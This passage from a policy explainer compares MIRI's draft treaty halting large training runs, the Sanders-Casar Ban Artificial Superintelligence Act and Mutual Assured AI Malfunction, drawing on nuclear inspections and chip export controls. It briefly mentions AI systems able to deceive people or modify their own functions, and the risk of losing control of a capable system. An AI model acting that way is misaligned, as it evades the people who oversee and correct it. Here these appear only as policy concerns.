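Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their treaty is one of three prominent designs. Another is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. The third, which needs no new law, comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that countries could deter one another by threatening sabotage.

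| | MIRI's draft treaty | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is off limits | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and some research | Superintelligence; also, until rules exist, work on models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Any country's bid to dominate others through AI |
| Who checks | International inspectors and national intelligence agencies | A new federal department | Each country's intelligence agencies |
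| Penalty | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, attack | Up to 20 years in prison; the "corporate death penalty" for companies | Cyberattacks, and if necessary physical attacks on data centres |

#### The MIRI treaty

The treaty would begin with the United States and China and later take in other countries. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a limit low enough to rule out another model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. People could keep using existing models. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree to each run, and the treaty's technical body could pause it if the results were alarming.

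The chip limit is meant to make secret training too slow to be worthwhile. At 500 trillion operations a second per chip, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. To find larger clusters, governments would track chips from the factory, watch power consumption, protect whistleblowers and demand inspections at short notice. They would also interview researchers, which Scher and colleagues think is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI.

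A country accused of cheating would have five days to respond. If the accusation held up, the treaty's council could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. Members could attack a facility only in an emergency or after trying everything else, and would have to publicly explain why. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, during which the others could act to stop it from keeping the means to build superintelligence.

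The main objection is that neither government wants such a treaty. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and described AI as a race that the United States was winning, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis. The breaches of 2026 were a crisis of sorts, but the main American response was a voluntary accord. MIRI also argues that the two countries can begin with smaller steps. They could promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up emergency lines between officials, warn each other of large training runs and test inspection methods together. These steps would be useful even if the full treaty never followed.

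The treaty also becomes less adequate the longer governments wait to sign it. It mainly controls training, and Scher and colleagues warn that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments must also control who runs it. That would require more intrusive inspections, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. If employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are right that their companies' strongest internal models are too dangerous to release, a treaty signed now might need these controls from the start.

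Scher and colleagues would keep the halt in place until alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the relevant problems, which could take decades. They admit that leaders might eventually have to choose between trusting the treaty and fearing that a secret project was about to succeed.

#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

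An earlier summary of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released Astra on the day they announced the bill, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, so the earlier definition could have covered a product already on sale. Even under the later definition, a court might have to decide whether "human" performance means that of an average person or the best expert, and which tests count.

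It is also unclear how the bill treats the warning signs it calls "precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a sign officials should watch for. A ban on every model able to deceive people would probably cover most current frontier models.

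The bill would introduce the kind of licensing that current laws lack. Companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced models. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would review their plans before development began, and they would need its approval before releasing a model to the public. The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, require developers to remove dangerous abilities, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The sponsors compare the bill's maximum prison sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

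The bill would pause work on any model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. About 30 models had passed that level by 2025. A president could make the pause last for years by delaying appointments, or end it quickly by hiring fast and issuing weak rules.

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that the ban would sacrifice medical and economic benefits and that China would not stop just because the United States did. The sponsors reply that the bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. This only partly answers the objection, because the pause would start before countries had reached an agreement. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimate that a Chinese company might catch up after only about six months if the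 United States paused alone. A short pause could still be worthwhile if the government used the time to write safety rules, but a permanent ban needs other countries to join.

ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill, but reports that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill will lapse in early January if Congress hasn't passed it.

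#### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a country seemed close to building an AI that would give it power over all others, it would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would sabotage the project before it finished. They might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. If every country expects sabotage, none has much reason to try to build such an AI.

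Deterrence depends on how likely rivals are to detect a project in time to stop it. Suppose a country values success at 100 and being sabotaged at −50. If rivals detect and stop the project with probability *q*, an attempt is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 50*q* on average, which is negative only if *q* is above two thirds. A country that thought it had an even chance of hiding its project would go ahead.

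MIRI's *Summary* of four ways that governments might respond to AI raises this problem of detection, and adds that threats and sabotage could lead to war. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that rivals can already spy on AI companies and that large data centres are easy to find and damage. To reduce the risk of escalation, they suggest that countries explain in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities and let one another see more of what they are doing. These precautions are sensible, but the reply depends on projects staying large. As algorithms improve, a dangerous project could fit into a building that nobody would identify from satellite images.

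Unlike the treaty and the Act, deterrence also leaves a gap for commercial projects. MIRI points out that countries that had stopped racing for military advantage might still build very capable systems for economic reasons and lose control of one. Rivals might see no reason to sabotage a project that seemed purely commercial.

Sabotage has had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in a 1981 bombing raid, but Iraq responded by expanding its weapons programme in secret, which made the programme harder to monitor.

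### What nuclear inspections can teach

MIRI's treaty borrows heavily from arms control. Its central ban resembles the first article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, and its cameras and sensors are modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The precedent is encouraging overall. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspections were only one reason for this. American security guarantees also persuaded several allies not to have their own bombs. South Africa gave up its weapons, and inspectors were able to check its account of the programme.

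The failures are of different kinds. Iraq allowed inspectors into its declared sites while running a secret programme, which they uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then sought broader rights to visit undeclared sites. Inspectors also didn't find Libya's secret programme before the government gave it up in 2003. In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors found in 1992 that the country's plutonium didn't match its declarations, but other countries failed to stop the programme. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

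An AI treaty would need to avoid both problems. Scher and colleagues address the Iraqi one by requiring governments to search for existing chips instead of relying on declarations. They address the North Korean one by requiring 12 months' notice of withdrawal instead of three, and by including an explicit right to act against a country that leaves. Their short-notice inspections are less reassuring, because they are taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and no member requested one in that treaty's first 25 years.

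Chips are easier to control than nuclear material in two respects. A manufacturer can build in a lock that disables a chip when its licence expires, which is impossible with uranium. Chips also become obsolete within years, while plutonium stays usable for thousands of years, so controlling new supplies gradually reduces what violators can do with chips they already have.

The differences that favour cheats are probably more important. For decades, the IAEA has treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb. Better software can't cut that amount to a third each year, but it may do so for the compute needed for a dangerous model. Inspectors can detect enriched uranium from traces on a swab, and finding it where it doesn't belong is evidence of a violation. Finding an AI chip proves little, because the same chip can translate documents or train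 a banned model. Inspectors have to check what the chip is doing, and Scher acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

Finally, unlike a stolen bomb, a stolen file of weights can be copied any number of times. Chip controls could still limit how many copies ran at once and how fast, but the ease of copying is a good reason to control powerful models before anyone trains them, as the treaty tries to do, rather than rely on recovering them afterwards.

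### What export controls have achieved

No country has a general cap on the computing power used to train AI. The closest measure in force is US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. They are meant to keep China behind and do not limit training in the United States. But enforcing them does test whether governments can keep track of chips.

The record so far suggests that governments can track AI chips only roughly. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would be enough for about five training runs of the size described at the start of this section. The width of the range matters as much as the number, because a treaty that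 forbade hidden clusters of 17 chips would need far better records than governments had then.

Chinese companies could also legally avoid the controls by renting chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule therefore depends on who uses a chip as well as where the chip is, as any international cap would have to.

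The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips. This is a company's forecast, not a measured result, and the rule is less than three weeks old. It supports the claim that access to chips limits what a developer can do, but it also suggests that losing chips slows a capable developer without stopping it. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a company that lost two thirds of its computing power could make up the loss in about a year, as long as it had enough chips left to do the research.

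Pressure of this kind could also weaken chip controls in the long run, because every restriction gives China another reason to build its own supply chain. MIRI warns that controlling compute will be much less promising if the number of suppliers grows. Congress was nevertheless considering stricter chip controls in early December as part of its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

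On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls, which would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers companies that deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but not foreigners who use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

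The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but the draft would do little to limit what a model can do or who can use it. It exempts technology that is already public, including open-weight models, and provides for simpler licensing of future open-source exports. Both governments are building offices that license AI exports and track who receives them. Officials could use that experience to enforce a joint limit, though each country now uses its controls to protect its own position.
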